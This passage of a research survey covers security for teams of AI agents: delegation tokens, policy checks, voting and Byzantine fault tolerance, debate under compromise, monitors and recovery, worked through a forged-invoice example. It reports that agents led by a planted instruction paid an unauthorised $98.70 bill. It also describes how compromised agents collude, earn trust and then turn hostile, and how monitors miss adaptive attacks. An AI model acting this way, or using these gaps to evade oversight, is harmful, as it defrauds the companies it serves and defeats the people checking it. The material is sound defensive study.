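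Agentic JWT is not yet a standard. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), which describes it, is an informational draft submitted to the IETF and expires on 29 December 2026.

### SentinelAgent's verified chains

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026; unrelated to the anomaly detector of the same name) puts a central service in charge of delegation. The service is ordinary software, not a language model. When one agent wants to delegate a task to another, it asks the service for a token, because agents can't sign tokens themselves. The service checks that the permissions being passed on are a subset of the delegating agent's own, then signs a token that lists both agents, the task, the permissions, the company's policies and an expiry time.

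Each token also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. An investigator could use these fingerprints to trace a payment back through the payment agent and the coordinator to the employee's request.

The service makes three further checks. Before it issues a token, it compares the task's stated purpose with the user's original request. When the agent acts, the service allows only calls on a fixed list. Afterwards, it checks that the output is of a permitted type. In Patil's example, an agent that may only read benefit records tries to send data to an outside service, and the call is blocked because it is not on the list. The agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile, which the output check blocks.

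Patil tested these checks on 516 simulated scenarios, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate work.

| Check in use | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the task, with an off-the-shelf model | 20 of 150 |
| Permitted calls | 130 of 150 |
| Permitted types of output | 20 of 150 |
| All three | 150 of 150 |

The service blocked none of the legitimate work. However, Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and built each category of attack so that at least one check could catch it. The perfect score therefore shows that the software enforces its lists correctly, but reveals little about attacks that stay within those lists.

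The purpose check is the only one based on what the user wanted, but the other two checks stopped all 150 attacks without it. Patil reports that the purpose check caught 88.3% of attacks after its model was trained on 190 examples of delegated government work. In a separate test against carefully reworded attacks, it caught only 13%. Patil accepts that an attack would succeed if it had a harmless-sounding purpose, used a permitted call and produced a permitted type of output. For example, an attacker could get an agent with permission to edit bank details to save a false account number.

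The central service must also be trustworthy, because anyone who took it over could issue any token. Patil suggests running three copies and requiring two of them to sign.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, applies similar ideas to shopping. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. A customer who is present signs a mandate for the exact items and price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the customer signs the conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline. A further mandate shows the payment network that an agent took part in the purchase. The seller and the payment company can check the signatures without relying on the agent's account of what the customer wanted.

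The invoice team could use a mandate that covers one payment of $8,000 for one invoice, to the account that was on file before the forged email arrived. If the supplier-records agent saved the thief's account number, a payment to that account wouldn't match the mandate, and the software that checks payments before they reach the bank would refuse it. But a mandate that named only the supplier and the amount wouldn't stop the theft, because the supplier's record would contain the thief's account.

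The person signing the mandate also has to know the details are right. If the false number is already on the screen when the employee signs, the signature authorises a payment to the thief. The protocol's first version dealt mainly with card payments to merchants, so a company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer would need a similar check from its bank or in its own payment software.

### Fixed paths between agents

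A company can also use ordinary software to control which agents may call which others. In the invoice team, the software might let the mail reader report only to the coordinator, and let only the payment agent call the bank. The coordinator could then pass on permission to make a payment without being able to make one itself.

The order in which agents call one another matters, so a list of permitted pairs isn't enough. For example, the coordinator may give the payment agent a task only after the compliance checker has approved the payment. ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues proposed in 2025, therefore specifies whole sequences of calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes its two stages. In the planning stage, a language model uses only trusted information to draw up a graph of permitted calls and write a rule for each connection.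 When the agents start work, fixed software blocks any call that isn't in the graph, and a language model judges whether each remaining call obeys its rule.

How persuasive an email is doesn't affect the graph check, though it might affect the model that judges the written rules. The main weakness is that the model doing the planning may draw up a graph or rules that are too permissive, and these stay in force for the whole task. The invoice team does much the same work every day, so the company's staff could write its graph by hand and test it in advance.

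Outside text can also change what an agent does even when the team follows an approved path between its agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore require every tool call in the team to follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Running CaMeL on each agent doesn't guarantee this because, as mentioned earlier, it leaves a gap when one agent passes outside text to another. In their version for teams, agents send instructions and outside data separately, and the receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions.

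In tests, using CaMeL on each agent cut the average attack success rate to 0.2%, and the version for teams cut it to 0.0%, so the measured gain from the team version was small. It is worth using mainly because it closes a known gap, which matters more if attackers start to target it. But the team version still passes along the thief's account number as data, so the company needs a separate rule about what the supplier-records agent may do with that number.

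### Checking messages against declared policies

Developers could write a rule of that kind in *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025), which checks the messages between agents as well as their calls to tools. It makes agents write messages with fixed fields instead of free text. Before a message reaches another agent, software compares it with the policies the developers have declared. The software can then deliver the message, block it, hide some of its fields, or deliver it and log a warning.

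Policies can also depend on what happened earlier. In one test, a hospital agent could contact patients only if another agent had looked up their details within the past hour. A policy for the invoice team could let the supplier-records agent save a new account number only if a clerk has confirmed that exact number by telephone within the past day.

Cui and colleagues tested Maris on three teams that used GPT-4o-mini, with 20 tasks each. The teams handled hospital outreach, a coffee company's supply chain and travel bookings. In the hospital and travel teams, one compromised agent tried to collect personal data it didn't need. It either just read the messages it received or also used planted instructions to ask for more. The table shows how often private data reached that agent.

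| Team | Reading messages, no Maris | Also asking for data, no Maris | Either method, with Maris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outreach | 80% | 75% | 0% |
| Travel booking | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Both teams still completed all their tasks. Maris also blocked every simulated violation of the rules about consent and up-to-date information, including the supply-chain team's attempts to use a supplier's data after the supplier had withdrawn consent. The checks increased running time by an average of 4.9%, ranging from 1.1% for the supply-chain team to 9.3% for the travel team.

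The rates without Maris were high largely because these two teams used a group chat that sent every message to every agent, so the compromised agent often only had to read. A company could prevent many such leaks without Maris by sending each message only to the agents that need it. The zeros show that Maris enforced the policies written for these cases, but it can't block a violation that no policy covers.

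Writing the policies takes some skill because Maris uses a formal logical language. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate two privacy requirements into that language, ten times each. All 20 versions caught the violations in the test, but one also blocked legitimate work because it was missing quotation marks. Cui and colleagues recommend that a developer review policies written by a model before they are used.

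### Agents created during a task

Some agents can create new agents to help them, and a list written in advance may have no entry for a helper that didn't exist at the time. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined three open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. They found four faults in how new agents receive information and authority, although not every framework had all four:

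- A new agent could inherit all of its creator's memory, including any planted instruction.
- It could use tools that its job didn't require.
- If someone later corrected the creator's memory, the new agent could keep working from the old version.
- An agent could shut down another agent that it hadn't created, even one doing a safety check.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated all four faults in a standard installation of OpenClaw, then confirmed them with models from five other vendors. This suggests the faults come from the framework and switching models wouldn't fix them.

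One proposed remedy for excessive authority is a central registry. When an agent creates a helper, the registry records the tools and powers that the helper's role requires, and the creator can't grant any it lacks. Ordinary software checks the registry before each action. An agent can shut down only the agents it created, and nobody can change a helper's permissions after registration, which removes one thing an attacker might try to alter.

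For memory, one proposal is to divide the creator's information into labelled parts and copy only those that suit the helper's role. A shared log would record later corrections and withdrawals, and the helper would check it before acting on anything it had inherited.

Suppose the coordinator creates a helper to match 40 invoices with the company's orders. The helper needs the invoices and the orders, but not the suppliers' emails or permission to make payments. If a clerk discovered that an invoice was forged and marked it as withdrawn in the log, the helper would find that entry before using the invoice.

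These remedies depend on accurate labelling, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work. A planted instruction could still reach the helper in a part of memory that the helper is allowed to receive. The log helps only after someone has noticed and recorded the problem.

### Cancelling authority

A company may need to revoke a token, which means cancelling it before it expires. If the coordinator has already delegated part of its authority to other agents, revoking only the coordinator's token could let them keep using theirs. Patil's service therefore revokes a token together with every token derived from it.

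How quickly this takes effect depends on how often the software checks. Patil requires a check before every high-risk action, such as a payment or a deletion, so a cancelled agent can take no more of those actions. For medium-risk actions, such as reading personal data, agents check at regular intervals:

actions possible after cancellation ≤ time between checks × actions per unit of time

An agent that checks once a minute and reads two records a second could read up to 120 more records before its next check. Low-risk actions, such as reading public data, are only audited afterward.

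Tokens are harder to revoke when a service can check them without contacting the issuer, because the service may keep accepting a token after it is cancelled. Short expiry times limit how long this can last. If tokens expire after five minutes, a cancelled one remains usable for at most five minutes, but agents have to renew their tokens more often.

*Optional Traps* (2026) tested a system that used a fake credential as bait and automatically cut off any agent that used it. In one run, three attacking agents used the bait 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. The system cut them off immediately and refused their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access because each had its own identity. In another run, a legitimate agent lost its access because it used the bait, even though it already had the correct credential. If that happened to the payment agent, the company might pay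 its suppliers late.

Revoking an agent's authority, even immediately, stops only its future actions. Yang and colleagues describe revoking authority as an open problem once credentials or stored information have spread through a team. Suppose the supplier-records agent saves the thief's account number at 9:05 and the company cancels the agent's token at 9:10, but the number stays in the database. The following week, the payment agent receives a new, valid grant to pay the supplier $8,000, looks up the account number, and sends the money to the thief.

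## Group decisions when some agents are compromised

The supplier-records agent had already saved the thief's account number when the company cancelled the agent's token. To prevent this, the company could require several agents to approve a change before anyone saves it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that organisations increasingly use panels of language models to check facts, review code and judge other models' work.

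A panel of voting agents is useful if a mistake or a planted instruction affects only a few members, because the others can outvote them. To control the decision, an outsider must influence either enough members to swing the vote or the agent that combines the votes. A successful attack can do more harm than fooling a single agent, because someone who sees five approvals has less reason to check the decision.

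### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose five agents review each change of bank details, each gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three of them err:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

So the majority errs about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for one agent.

Now suppose that a thief has compromised some of the reviewers, who always vote to approve the thief's account number.

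| Compromised reviewers | Honest reviewers who must err | Chance that the majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 3 of 5 | 0.9% |
| 1 | at least 2 of 4 | 5.2% |
| 2 | at least 1 of 3 | 27.1% |
| 3 | none | 100% |

With two compromised reviewers, the thief still doesn't control the majority but is about 30 times as likely to succeed as with none.

The company could require all five to approve, so that one honest reviewer who notices the fraud can stop it. But if each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the panel would refuse 41% of genuine changes (1 − 0.9⁵), and a single compromised reviewer could block every change. The best voting threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often the reviewers make the same mistakes.

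### When agents make the same mistakes

If all five reviewers' errors have the same cause, they are all wrong in the same 10% of cases, so the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. The cause might be a false document they all read, a flaw in their shared instructions, or a planted instruction that works on the model they all run on. Their agreement is then little better evidence than one agent's opinion.

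Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes a group of n similar models is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. When ρ is 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent votes, and a hundred are worth only about 2.

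Even predictions based on correlations between pairs of models can be too optimistic. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote among these models could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. The estimate is rough because it depends on 17 problems, and mistakes in the benchmark's answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

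Models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting couldn't identify which one.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

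Engineers who build systems from many computers have long had to deal with computers that may fail in any way, including by sending false information. They call such computers Byzantine, after a thought experiment in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

Besides casting a bad vote, a compromised agent can tell different agents different things. Suppose a compromised coordinator tells the payment agent that a change is approved and tells the compliance checker that it is rejected. When the two compare what they were told, the payment agent can't tell whether the coordinator gave different answers or the compliance checker is misreporting what it heard.

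Classical Byzantine fault tolerance solves this if the group is large enough. Let n be the number of members and f the number that may be faulty. An honest member can't wait for everyone, because the faulty ones may never reply, so it has to decide after n − f replies. The missing replies may come from honest members with slow connections, in which case all f faulty members could be among those that replied. For honest replies to outnumber faulty ones even then,

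(n − f) − f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

A group of seven can therefore tolerate two faulty members, but a group needs at least ten to tolerate three. The five agents in the invoice team could tolerate one. If messages are signed and always arrive by a known deadline, some protocols need fewer members.

The guarantee requires that no more than f members are faulty. It also requires a fixed list of members with reliable identities, since an attacker who could join under several names could exceed any limit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads, and that even honest language models give varying answers. A company can reduce the variation by making its agents choose between "approve" and "reject". The spread is harder to prevent, because one email may mislead every agent that reads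 it.

Even when these conditions hold, the protocol guarantees only that the honest agents settle on the same value and that, if they all started with the same value, they keep it. That value may be false, so if every honest agent believes the forged email, they will all agree on the thief's account number.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language models reached consensus on school mathematics problems with up to six of seven members malicious. This doesn't refute the classical limit, because that limit covers the worst possible behaviour and the experiment tested only particular attackers. A model can also check a sum for itself, which it can't do for a question such as whether an account number belongs to a supplier.

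Some voting schemes adapt the classical protocols by giving agents unequal votes. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes one that gives more weight to agents with better reputations. Another weights votes by the confidence each agent reports in its own answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises this approach because attackers may lie about their confidence, and proposes instead that the agents receiving an answer judge how much confidence it deserves. Attackers then can't gain weight by lying about their own confidence, but the receiving agents must be able to recognise a bad answer.

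### Debates with compromised members

Agents can also debate before they decide, which lets honest members correct one another but also lets compromised members persuade them. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five agents and a coordinator, all running on GPT-4o. Each agent answered a question, read the others' answers and revised its own, and then the coordinator chose the final answer.

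The researchers compromised one, two or three of the five agents and gave the group 100 questions. They counted an attack as successful if the group gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without the attack.

| Compromised agents | All argue for the same wrong answer | Each chooses its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

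The coordinator weighed the evidence instead of counting votes, which helped because three agents arguing for the same answer would have won every simple majority vote. Newer models did better, with three colluding agents succeeding 6.9% of the time on GPT-5 and 3.3% on GPT-6 Astra. But when the researchers compromised the coordinator, every attack succeeded.

At most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. That figure understates the attackers' influence because it leaves out honest agents that became unsure. In one case, both honest agents began with the right answer and ended up undecided, and the coordinator chose the colluders' answer.

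Debate was more dangerous when agents could act. In one task, the user had authorised only a change of address, but a planted instruction led the agents to a bill. Before the debate, two of the five agents recommended paying it. Afterwards all five recommended it, and the coordinator sent $98.70. A single agent given the same task read the bill but didn't pay. This is one case, but across the office tasks with planted instructions, the measured effects were worse with debate than with a single agent in 11 of 12 comparisons.

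The agents in these debates could often work out an answer for themselves. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested groups in which each member saw only part of a story and the group had to establish the facts together. It tested three models on 120 stories each, running every story once with all members honest and once with an important witness lying. A majority of the other members reached the truth in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the runs with a liar. The invoice team is closer to this experiment than to the debates if only the mail reader sees the email, because the other agents have nothing to compare its report with.

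A company may get more accurate decisions from a team of AI agents if they vote without debating first. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave some agents false information and compared debate with a majority vote. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on ethics questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate, because the misinformed agent persuaded others instead of being outvoted. Debate helped only when most of the agents were misinformed. These agents were honestly mistaken, so a deliberate liar might do more damage.

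### Misleading a group with true statements

A group can also reach a false conclusion even when everything it reads is true. Suppose an agent learns that a supplier's founder has resigned and that a delivery is late. It may conclude that the supplier is failing, when in fact the founder retired and snow closed the road. Checking each statement separately would not reveal the mistake.

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether true social media posts about real news events could lead AI analysts to false conclusions when the posts were selected and arranged to suggest them. For each conclusion, five analysts running on the same model read the posts. On average, analysts accepted the false conclusion 74.4% of the time with eight commercial models and 70.6% with six open ones.

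A majority vote among the analysts endorsed the false conclusion in more than half of cases. A separate AI judge that could read the original posts did slightly better, but it also endorsed the false conclusion more than half the time. This is expected when five copies of one model read the same selected evidence. Most of the models are now old, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the newest, did best at 42.4%.

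### Giving reliable members more weight

If some members are usually right and others usually wrong, their votes should not count equally. For two possible answers and independent errors, the best weight for a member that is right with probability r is

weight = log(r / (1 − r))

A member that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right half the time gets 0. A member that is right only 20% of the time gets −1.4, so its vote for an answer counts against that answer.

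In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) built on this rule for panels of three fairly small models. They estimated each member's reliability from questions with known answers, and found about 25 were enough. Hostile members scored between 0.18 and 0.24 and honest ones between 0.55 and 0.66, so the method could count a hostile member's vote as evidence against the answer it chose.

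Weighting votes by past accuracy works only if a member behaves as badly during the scoring as it does later. A patient attacker can have its agent answer honestly until the agent has earned a high score. Suppose one agent has been right 95% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.9, and four honest agents have each been right 65% of the time, which gives them weights of 0.6 each, or 2.5 together. If the first agent then turns hostile, it can outvote the other four. With equal votes, it would lose four to one. Stan and Napoletano acknowledge that such an agent keeps its influence until someone recalculates the scores.

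The company also needs to know which past decisions were right. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025), a separate model judges each agent's contribution and updates its score after every question. In groups of five with three hostile members, showing the coordinator these scores raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5 on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%. A plain majority vote was even more accurate on those problems, partly because hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer. Replacing the judge with a weaker model cut Qwen's accuracy by 54%. Scoring the invoice team's agents would be harder still, because the company may not learn that it approved a theft until the supplier complains weeks later.

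Several designs make earned trust harder to exploit. In *DynaTrust* (2026), trust rises slowly and falls sharply after a confirmed harmful action. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) keeps a separate score for each kind of work, so a good record in coding earns no trust in medicine. A score also drifts halfway back to neutral every 30 days. For important decisions, the system uses a cautious estimate of reliability, which for an agent with a perfect record over n decisions is

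n / (n + 3.84)

Ten correct decisions therefore earn a score of 72%, and a hundred earn 96%. This makes the attacker wait longer, but an agent could still handle a hundred small invoices correctly and then approve one large theft.

In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore also check each agent's current answer, so that a suspicious answer counts for less whatever the agent's record. Their system also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, which requires knowing which model each agent uses. They tested it against seven kinds of attack, including agents that first built up a reputation. On a mathematics benchmark, its average accuracy under attack was 62.0%, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative, and it beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions. But its checks rely partly on agreement among the agents and on a small model's assessment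 of each answer, and both could fail if a forged email looks genuine to the agents and the small model.

An outsider who attacks by email may not need to earn trust, because a forged email can mislead an honest agent that already has a good record.

### Abstaining when support is weak

A panel doesn't have to decide every case. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use a statistical method called conformal prediction to choose which cases to send to a person:

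1. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the software averages them.
2. The software does the same for past cases with known answers, and sets a threshold low enough that the right answer would have passed it in about 95% of them.
3. In a new case, it keeps every answer whose average probability reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one answer remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

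The answers kept will include the right one at least 95% of the time, if new cases resemble past ones. The guarantee also covers cases that go to a person, so fewer than 95% of the system's own actions may be right.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 questions from eight professional subjects, using Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. After four rounds of debate, the three models were unanimous on 4,020 questions and wrong on 586 of those. The method flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. About 4% of the unanimous answers it didn't flag were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

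Results varied widely by subject. In law, the system would have sent 93.8% of all questions to a person. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the unanimous wrong answers. A simpler rule, which flagged any case where the top answer's average probability was below 95%, caught nearly as many errors (79.4%) with slightly fewer false alarms (26.8%). The simpler rule lacks the statistical guarantee, but an attacker can undermine that guarantee by sending cases unlike the past ones. The main tests included no attackers.

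Under the simpler rule, one compromised agent out of three can't get a fraudulent change approved if the two honest agents are certain it's fraudulent. At most, it can report the opposite with equal certainty, which lowers the average for the right answer to 67% and sends the case to a person. The attacker can therefore cause delays and extra work, but can't steal the money without also misleading the others.

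### Using different models and sources

A company can make shared errors less likely by choosing models that tend to fail on different questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared deliberately varied groups with groups of similar ability. The varied groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The biggest improvement, on a very hard exam, was 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but the varied groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority. This is a good trade for a change of bank details, because a clerk can look into the case when the panel disagrees.

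Buying models from different companies may not provide much variety. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones. Attacks can also work on more than one model, as many did in the public competition described earlier.

Different sources of information would help more against the forged email than different models would. Five models that read only that email all lack the fact they need, which is whether the supplier sent it. The company could give one reviewer the clerk's record of a phone call to the supplier. That reviewer would also need the power to block the change, because under majority rule the other four, who had read only the email, could outvote it.

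## Monitoring, containment and recovery in a team of agents

If no reviewer blocks the change of bank details, the thief's account number goes into the supplier database, and the company has until the next payment to notice. It must then stop the number from spreading and remove it from everywhere it has already reached.

### How a monitor works

A monitor is software that follows what the whole team does, whereas the filters described earlier check one piece of text at a time. It receives copies of the agents' messages, their tool calls and their changes to shared memory. It uses these to build a graph in which each agent is a point and each message is an arrow from sender to receiver. Following the arrows backwards from the agent that made a payment shows which agents could have influenced it.

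The monitor then compares the graph with the expected pattern, which can be a set of rules, such as "the mail reader never calls the bank", or a statistical model of the team's normal work. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests running fast rules first, then a slower language model. It also notes that some threats, such as repeated probing for personal information, show up only across a series of messages.

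When the departure from the pattern is large enough, the monitor can stop a message, alert a person, or isolate an agent by cutting its connections. But isolating an agent also halts the work that depends on it. Cutting off the mail reader means nobody reads the suppliers' mail, and cutting off the coordinator stops the whole team.

### Isolating agents after they speak

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that acts after each round of discussion. It turns what every agent said, and to whom, into numbers. A graph neural network, a model that scores each point in a graph partly from its neighbours, then estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised. The monitor cuts the outgoing connections of the agents it flags, so they can't influence anyone in the next round. The researchers trained the monitor on labelled examples of attacks.

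In the tests, some agents had false information or planted instructions from the start. The researchers' "attack success rate" is the share of agents that gave a wrong or harmful response, so it includes ordinary mistakes. In one test, agents running on GPT-4o-mini and connected in a star network answered common-sense questions. The rate rose from 29.1% before any discussion to 48.8% after three rounds without the monitor. With the monitor, it was 29.1% after three rounds, so the monitor stopped the spread but did not reduce the rate below its starting level.

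Results for attacks through tools depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini agents connected in a star, the monitor cut the rate from 40.2% to 3.6%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate rose in all four connection patterns tested, including from 16.7% to 25.0% in the star. Wang and colleagues trained the monitor on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents and emphasise how well it transfers to other models, but a company would need to check that on its own team of agents.

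They also acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the monitor identifies an attacker. Agents in a debate can correct the error in the next round, but the invoice team may already have sent the payment.

### Checking the path as well as the message

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes tools as well as agents in the graph. (Patil's delegation service of the same name is a different system.) Before the team starts work, a language model uses the agents' roles and permissions to draft a list of normal and suspicious paths, which security staff correct. As the agents work, the monitor checks each agent, each message and the path as a whole. If a path looks suspicious but no single step does, the monitor checks the steps again with a stricter threshold. If it still finds no suspicious step, it passes the case to a person.

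The researchers tried this on an email assistant with three agents and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. The monitor detected both attacks on the email assistant and the one on Magentic-One. With just three attacks and no detection or false-alarm rates, the study shows that the design can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

The email assistant also shows why a monitor needs more than a graph. The attacks followed routes that legitimate email could take too, so the monitor had to examine the contents of the messages and tool calls. Likewise, the forged email in the invoice team takes the same path as a real change of bank details would.

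### Predicting a message's effect before delivery

Shi, Wang and colleagues argue in *SAIGuard* (2026) that detecting an agent after it has acted is often too late, because isolating the agent can't recover data it has already leaked. Their monitor holds each message and estimates how delivering it would affect the team. It does this by using a graph neural network to simulate several rounds of communication between the agents. The estimate is rough, but the monitor doesn't need to run the agents themselves.

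A second model, trained only on normal work, tries to reconstruct the simulated state of the team. It does this accurately for familiar states and badly for unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests an attack. The monitor flags a message when the error exceeds

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

where the median is the typical error in normal work and MAD is the typical distance from that median. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve. If normal errors have a median of 10 and a MAD of 2, the threshold is about 18.9.

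The monitor blocks hostile messages from outside. If someone has altered a message between two honest agents, the monitor discards it and prompts the sender to write it again, so both agents can keep working.

Shi and colleagues compared their design with G-Safeguard on teams of eight agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average attack success rates across four patterns of connection.

| Attack | No monitor | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
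|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Attack through a tool | 54.1% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% | 39.7% | 3.4% |
| Message altered in transit | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 17.4% | 5.4% |

About three-quarters of SAIGuard's advantage over G-Safeguard comes from poisoned memory. On prompt injection the two are nearly level.

It's also not clear how much the simulation itself contributes. When the researchers removed it, a score that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% on poisoned memory. Much of the benefit may come just from checking messages before delivery.

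### What the three designs need and where they are untested

| Design | What it must receive | When it acts | Not covered by its main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Every message, with its sender and receiver | After each round | Adaptive attacks, messages altered in transit (Shi and colleagues tested these later) |
| SentinelAgent | Messages and tool calls, plus each agent's role and permissions | While the agents work | Adaptive attacks, false entries left in shared memory |
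| SAIGuard | Every message before delivery, plus each agent's role, memory, tools and history | Before delivery | Adaptive attacks, images and audio |

The lack of adaptive attacks matters most, because such attacks defeated several filters that had looked excellent.

Many of the false claims in the G-Safeguard and SAIGuard tests were wrong answers to quiz questions, which other agents can check more easily than an account number. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a monitor that has learned the invoice team's normal traffic may not flag the mail reader's report.

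A written rule would probably work better here, such as one that holds any payment to an account number whose only source is an email. Like the policies described earlier, this rule needs a reliable provenance record.

### What limits a monitor

A monitor can't detect what its logs leave out. If an employee copies the account number into the database by hand, the graph may show no connection between the email and the payment. Small gaps add up as well. Suppose the number passes through four handovers and the log has an independent 90% chance of recording each one. The chance of a complete trail is

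0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

Yang and colleagues describe a related trade-off. A monitor attached to one agent may have a detailed history of that agent's neighbours but miss an attack that moves across the team. A monitor that covers the whole team can follow such an attack further, but often has only coarser records.

Some monitors are also language models reading text that an outsider wrote. He, Wu and colleagues accept that their monitor may be inconsistent or vulnerable to hostile input, although their threat model assumes that nobody has compromised it. Giving a monitor very little authority is therefore safer. If it can pause a payment but not make or redirect one, an outsider who misleads it can cause a delay or a missed alarm, but can't use it to send money. A long pause can still do harm, so a person should review each isolation promptly.

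The third limit is privacy. The company has tried to keep each agent's access narrow, but a monitor for the invoice team would hold suppliers' bank details, negotiated prices and internal mail in one place. Yang and colleagues point out that wider visibility concentrates both sensitive information and control in the monitoring system. The company could log only who sent what to whom, with a digital fingerprint of each message, and keep the full text in a separate store that few people can open. The monitor could not then assess the content of messages. Deleting old logs quickly also protects privacy, but the company may still need them weeks later, when a supplier complains about a missing payment.

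### Removing the false account number

Suppose a clerk realises at 11:00 that the email was forged, and the company isolates the mail reader. This stops new reports but does not undo what the other agents have already done. The thief's account number is in the supplier database and in the shared memory of open cases. The coordinator has written in its summary of the morning that the supplier has a new, approved account. A payment of $8,000 is scheduled for 16:00.

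The company should hold the payment first, because it may be impossible to get the money back later. It then has to find everything that came from the email. Yang and colleagues call these the descendants of the compromise, and they include every record that used the email, every record that used one of those, and so on:

email → mail reader's report → shared memory → coordinator's summary

mail reader's report → supplier database → scheduled payment

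According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' work, recovery needs a record of how evidence, memory, tools and actions depend on one another. An ordinary log lists events in order but doesn't record these dependencies.

Deciding what counts as a descendant is difficult with a language model. The false report was in the coordinator's context window while it handled, say, 40 other cases, so it could have affected any of them. Redoing all 40 would be safe but slow. Searching only for the account number would be faster but would miss a note that says "new account approved" without giving the number. A reasonable compromise is to redo everything about this supplier and have a clerk check the other payments before they go out.

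Next, the company withdraws the authority that came from the email. It has to cancel tokens and also withdraw the compliance checker's approval of the new account, because another agent could rely on that approval later. Any helper agents the coordinator created that morning may hold copies of both.

It is better to restore only this supplier's old account number, because rolling the whole database back to its state at 9:00 would also erase two hours of genuine changes. The agents need repair too. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that reverting rows in a database doesn't remove corrupted reasoning from a model's context window. A coordinator that still has the false report in its prompt might enter the wrong account number again. The company should restart it from a point before it read the report, without letting it repeat payments it had already made correctly.

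Finally, the company has to verify the repair. It could run the supplier's next invoice through the team with the bank connection switched off, and compare the payment's destination with an account number that a clerk has confirmed by phone. This is stronger evidence than a search that finds no copies of the false number, because it tests where the money would go.

None of this can reverse a payment that has already been sent. If the clerk had noticed at 17:00, the company would have had to ask its bank for help.

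### Tests of memory repair

According to Yang and colleagues, researchers study recovery much less than the spread of attacks and evaluate it less directly than prevention and containment. Existing tests cover only parts of the problem.

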